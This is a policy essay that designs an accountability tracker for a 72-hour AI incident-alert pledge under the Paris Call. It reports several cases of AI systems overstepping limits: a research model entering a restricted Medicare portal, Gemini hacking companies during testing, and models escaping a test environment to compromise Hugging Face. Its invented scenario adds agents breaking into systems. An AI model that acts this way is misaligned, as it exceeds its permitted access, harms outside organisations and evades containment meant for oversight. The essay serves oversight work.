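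Late alerts caused trouble in 2026. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's research models entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal at Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known since August and sent the alert to a general email address. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a similar delay at Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

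### Choosing one promise and its owners

The Paris Call's sentence on alerts covers too much for one tracker entry. It mentions alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies, as well as a common way of classifying incidents. The Global Governance Program's rules treat actions that need different tests as separate promises, so a reviewer doesn't have to give one grade to several things. The most useful promise to extract is that whoever discovers a serious incident tells those it affects. This duty covers all three kinds of alert, and the signers can work on classification separately.

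Each signer then names an owner. In a government, this could be the head of the national AI security institute or cyber security agency, and in a company, the executive in charge of incident response. The entry should name the post and a deputy, because people change jobs. Signers should choose both before they sign. The American open government secretariat had to look for owners afterwards.

Australia has not signed the Paris Call, so a pledge that protected only signers would not have covered the Medicare case. The rewritten pledge therefore requires alerts to any affected government. If that government has not signed, the alert goes to its national cyber security agency.

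### Defining a serious incident

Several laws already define reportable incidents, and pledge writers could conveniently borrow their definitions. Fischer and Presta describe the American and European rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) covers the Australian plans.

| Rule | Time allowed | Would it cover an AI system that breaks into an outside computer? |
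|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not; no such case has clearly met the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not; the definition is essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| Australia's planned law | Not yet set | Probably; the government's review mentions incidents of this kind |

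The European dispute is about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The EU's definition covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that the law may not cover future incidents. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

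For the pledge, borrowing the state laws' definition would leave out the very incidents that worried governments in 2026. A better definition uses yes-or-no tests. An incident is serious if an AI system does any of the following:

- enters a restricted part of an outside computer system without the owner's permission, when nobody had told it to attack that system
- gets round a control meant to contain, monitor or shut it down, and then acts outside the environment its operator had set
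- contributes to a death, a serious injury or the interruption of an essential service

The first test covers the Medicare and Hugging Face cases and, from what has been reported, the Gemini one. It leaves out criminals who deliberately use AI to hack, because there may be thousands of them and cyber security rules already deal with many such attacks. It will also include some trivial cases, such as an agent that guesses the password to a school's lunch menu, but that is tolerable if the first alert is short.

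Signers should try the definition on past incidents before they sign. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight escalation criteria against ten incidents, some real and some constructed, and identified common design choices that make such criteria systematically miss incidents.

The Paris Call also mentions "precursor signals of serious harm". These are worth sharing, but careful engineers could easily disagree about whether an odd test result is a precursor, so reporting them should be voluntary in the first year.

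### Dates and indicators

Every signer must have a working contact point by the first deadline, 31 March 2027, and must send alerts from the next day. Signers report every six months, which is often enough to reveal that an owner has left but not so often that reporting becomes a large burden.

A first alert is due within 72 hours of an employee first recording a suspected incident. Large developers will need staff who can meet that limit anyway, because New York and Illinois will require it when an incident is grave enough. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI has admitted it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia before finishing its investigation.

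If the clock starts at discovery, a company that monitors its models badly can find an incident late and still seem punctual. In the Medicare case, most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. The tracker should therefore also publish the date of the incident.

The alert needs only five items: what happened, when, which AI system did it, what it affected and whom to call. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for a fuller report, which could follow within 30 days.

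The indicator of activity is whether the contact point works. Twice a year, the reviewer sends each signer an unannounced test alert. The signer passes if a person, not an automatic reply, responds within 24 hours and correctly says which other offices need to know. The test should describe an AI system that went wrong without a human attacker, because Australia's procedures were weakest there. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found them well designed for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays within the Australian government too, so a faster email from OpenAI might not have been enough.

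The indicator of performance is the share of known incidents for which everyone affected got an alert within 72 hours. A company that hides an incident keeps it out of this calculation, so the reviewer needs other sources, including regulators, victims and newspapers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to document incidents, could help identify some of the hidden ones. The tracker should also record who revealed each incident first. It should not rank companies by how many incidents they had, because that would penalize those that look hardest for incidents.

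### Evidence, silence and changes

The evidence for each alert is the receipt from the contact point that got it and the company's record of when it discovered the incident. The owner signs a statement that this record is complete. The reviewer can check the receipt against the contact point's copy, but usually has to trust the discovery date unless the company grants access to its logs.

Signers must file a report even if they had no incidents, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for six months without incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents. The alert tracker would similarly mark a signer "No report" if its report were more than 30 days late, and would still count that signer in every total.

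The nutrition tracker is a good model for recording changes. The Global Nutrition Report's *A guide to the Nutrition Accountability Framework Commitment Progress Tracking* shows that participants see their original pledge in fields they cannot edit. They can report a wrong date or a typing error but cannot use the form to change the pledge's substance. If they have not measured the indicator, they must say why, for example because nobody collected the data.

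Signers should be able to change the substance of the alert pledge when they have good reason, such as a definition that misses a new type of incident. The log must show the old and new wording, the date, the reason and who asked for the change. A change applies only from the next six-month period. A signer that withdraws stays on the list with the date it left.

### The finished entry

| Field | Entry |
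|---|---|
| Pledge | From 1 April 2027, a signer that discovers a serious AI incident will alert everyone affected within 72 hours |
| Owner | One named post in each government and company, with a deputy |
| Recipients | The affected organisation and government; in countries that have not signed, the national cyber security agency |
| Serious incident | Any event that meets one of the three tests |
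| First deadline | A working contact point by 31 March 2027 |
| Reports | By 31 October 2027 and 30 April 2028, then every six months, even if nothing happened |
| Indicator of activity | Passes two unannounced drills a year |
| Indicator of performance | Share of known incidents with a full set of alerts within 72 hours; the target is all of them |
| Starting value | The same share for incidents in 2026, which the reviewer works out before April |
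| Evidence | Receipts, discovery records and a statement signed by the owner |
| Reviewer | A panel of three with no current ties to any signer |
| Silence | "No report" after 30 days; the signer stays in all totals |
| Changes | Public log; new wording applies from the next period |

In the starting value, OpenAI's alert to Australia would count as late, because it came about a month after discovery.

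### An invented first year

Suppose nine governments and nine companies sign this version. In the year to March 2028, the reviewers learn of 12 possible incidents. The signers sent alerts on time for seven, late for two and not at all for another two. The remaining incident is in dispute.

Contact points improve during the year, with 11 of the 18 passing the first drill and 16 passing the second. Most of the early failures have mundane causes, such as a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. The table shows the rules for each status and how many signers end the year with it.

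| Status | Rule | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Filed both reports, passed both drills and sent every alert on time | 1 | 1 |
| Ready | Filed both reports and passed both drills, but had no known incident | 4 | 3 |
| Partly kept | Filed both reports, but failed one drill or sent an alert late | 2 | 4 |
| Not kept | Filed both reports, but failed both drills or sent no alert for a known incident | 0 | 1 |
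| No report | More than 30 days late with either report | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed | Status depends on an undecided case | 1 | 0 |

Seven signers have the separate status "Ready" because they had nothing to report and have shown only that they answer messages. Counting them as having kept the pledge would raise the success rate from two of 18 (11%) to nine of 18 (50%).

The company with no report failed both drills, and a newspaper revealed that one of its agents had broken into a hospital's booking system. That is one of the two incidents without an alert. The company may have had others, and unlike in the nutrition surveys, nobody knows how many cases are missing. If it hid three more, the true share of on-time alerts would be seven of 15, or 47%, with the disputed case counted against its owner. The tracker can only publish the known figure and name the company that did not report.

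In the disputed case, an agent preparing an order for a customer found a supplier's password in the customer's files and used it to download the supplier's price list. The agent's developer told the supplier nine days later. The developer says this notice was a courtesy, since the supplier had given the customer the password and the customer had given the agent the files. The supplier says it never agreed to let an AI system in.

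Both arguments are reasonable, because the definition requires the owner's permission but does not say whether permission for a customer extends to the customer's software. Until the panel decides, the tracker publishes both positions and two results. If the event was a serious incident, the alert was late and signers were on time for seven of 12 incidents (58%). If it wasn't, they were on time for seven of 11 (64%). The panel should rule within 60 days and explain its reasoning. If it finds the wording unclear, the signers can amend it for the next period, but the company should not get a worse status because of a rule written after the event.

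To help estimate the pledge's added effect, the tracker should record for each incident whether a law, such as New York's or Illinois's, also required the alert. A rise in prompt alerts that no law required would be the best evidence that the pledge worked, though publicity about the Medicare case might also explain the rise.

### How much detail will governments sign?

The finished entry is far more precise than the Paris Call, so fewer governments may accept it. A summit host that wants many signers will prefer the original sentence, as will companies whose lawyers worry about a 72-hour limit. Safety groups such as CeSIA are likely to want the detailed version.

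A compromise is to keep the general declaration and put the detailed pledge in an annex that signers can join separately, as countries joined gift baskets at the nuclear summits. The list would then show who had signed the declaration but not the annex. But the governments and companies most in need of pressure could stay out with few consequences.

The United States would probably stay out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief has acknowledged that Washington opposes international AI regulation. But American companies can sign without their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris.

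### How much should the public see?

Journalists and researchers will want full incident reports. Companies will want to protect trade secrets, and security agencies will want to keep weaknesses secret until they are fixed. But if signers publish nothing, readers can't check any status the reviewer assigns.

For most incidents, the public needs only the dates, the names of the signers involved and the status. The reviewers can see the rest in confidence. A signer could ask to delay publication of even these basic facts until it had fixed the flaw, but for no more than 90 days. During the delay, the tracker would show that an incident was being withheld.

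Companies also fear that an honest alert will become evidence against them. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for people who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. It also recommended considering criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for developers whose models cause harm. Bot Mutiny cites the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who supports criminal liability because fines hardly hurt such wealthy companies. The protections and penalties are compatible if the law protects the alert but not the conduct it reports, although a company's lawyers may still advise it to delay the alert.

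### One promise or all of them?

The tracker covers only one promise from the Paris Call, and leaves out others such as those on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowers, to limit the number of reports. With 18 signers filing twice a year, one promise already produces 36 reports a year. Ten promises with a separate report for each would produce 360, and small governments would probably be the first to stop replying. Campaigners may still object to the omissions, and tracking every promise would be fairer to readers who want to know whether signers kept their word overall.

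The alert pledge is a sensible place to start because it is among the easiest to test. The tracker should list the other promises as "not tracked" so that nobody mistakes the one entry for an assessment of the whole declaration. Tracking only one promise could lead signers to focus on it and neglect the others.

In the alert pledge, serious incidents would count towards a signer's status but near misses would not, so reporting a near miss could not lower a signer's grade. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory reporting thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours combining mandatory and voluntary reporting.

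### Who checks, and at what cost?

Self-reporting costs the least, and many companies would prefer it. Governments might agree to review one another, since they already have channels for sharing secrets, but they may be reluctant to embarrass an ally. CSET recommends that companies report incidents to an independent outside body.

An independent reviewer needs access to a company's records. Companies sometimes grant it voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it let METR investigate after the Hugging Face incident. A regulator can compel a company to answer questions, but a reviewer of a voluntary pledge cannot. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the same incident insufficient and opened an investigation, and that the Commission later questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

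Sending 36 test alerts a year costs very little, but establishing when a company first suspected an incident could take weeks of interviews and reading log files. The panel could therefore check every receipt but investigate discovery dates only in disputed cases and a small random sample. Signers would have to agree to the random checks in advance, or the panel would end up examining only the companies that least needed it.

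### Where the tracker should live

| Host | Independence | Access | Funding | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit host | Weak, since it has signed the pledge itself | Strong, through leaders and chief executives | Its own budget | Weak, because hosts and leaders change |
| OECD | Moderate, since it answers to member governments | Strong, with a reporting system companies already use | Member governments | Strong |
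| UN office | Strong towards companies, weaker towards governments | Wide among governments, limited among companies | Would need new money | Strong once set up |
| Non-profit | Depends on its donors | Whatever signers allow | Grants | Often weak |

France convened the Paris Call and could start work soonest. But Macron's term ends in May 2027, a few weeks after the duty to send alerts would begin, and his successor may have other priorities. France would also run drills on its own contact point.

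A UN office would appeal to governments that resent rules made by small groups of rich countries. The UN already has a venue in its July dialogue, where its computing centre and its disaster risk office led the session on safe AI (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). China might also be more willing to take part there. It has relevant experience, since its national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response (Open Forum, *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*). However, agreeing on a mandate could take years, and companies may hesitate to send sensitive reports to an office that serves nearly every government.

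Non-profits are quicker and can be blunter. METR has investigated an AI incident, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they report incidents, and the Partnership on AI has promised a tracker of summit pledges. But governments could ignore drills from an organisation they had never agreed to answer, and a non-profit's grant can end as the second year's results come in.

The OECD is probably the best place for the register. It has an agreed definition of an AI incident, a reporting form and a monitor, and its AI partnership includes 46 countries and the EU. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call but are not OECD members, so they would need an equal say in how the tracker works. The OECD's main weakness is that it does not check whether the reports companies already file with it are true. Its members also might not welcome bad grades from the OECD's own staff.

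The OECD could therefore keep the register and run the drills while the separate panel decides each status. Signers would pay for three years in advance, so none could cut the budget after a bad result. They would see draft grades only to correct factual errors. Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. If governments create that body, the OECD could hand over the register, provided the original wording and the change log go with it.
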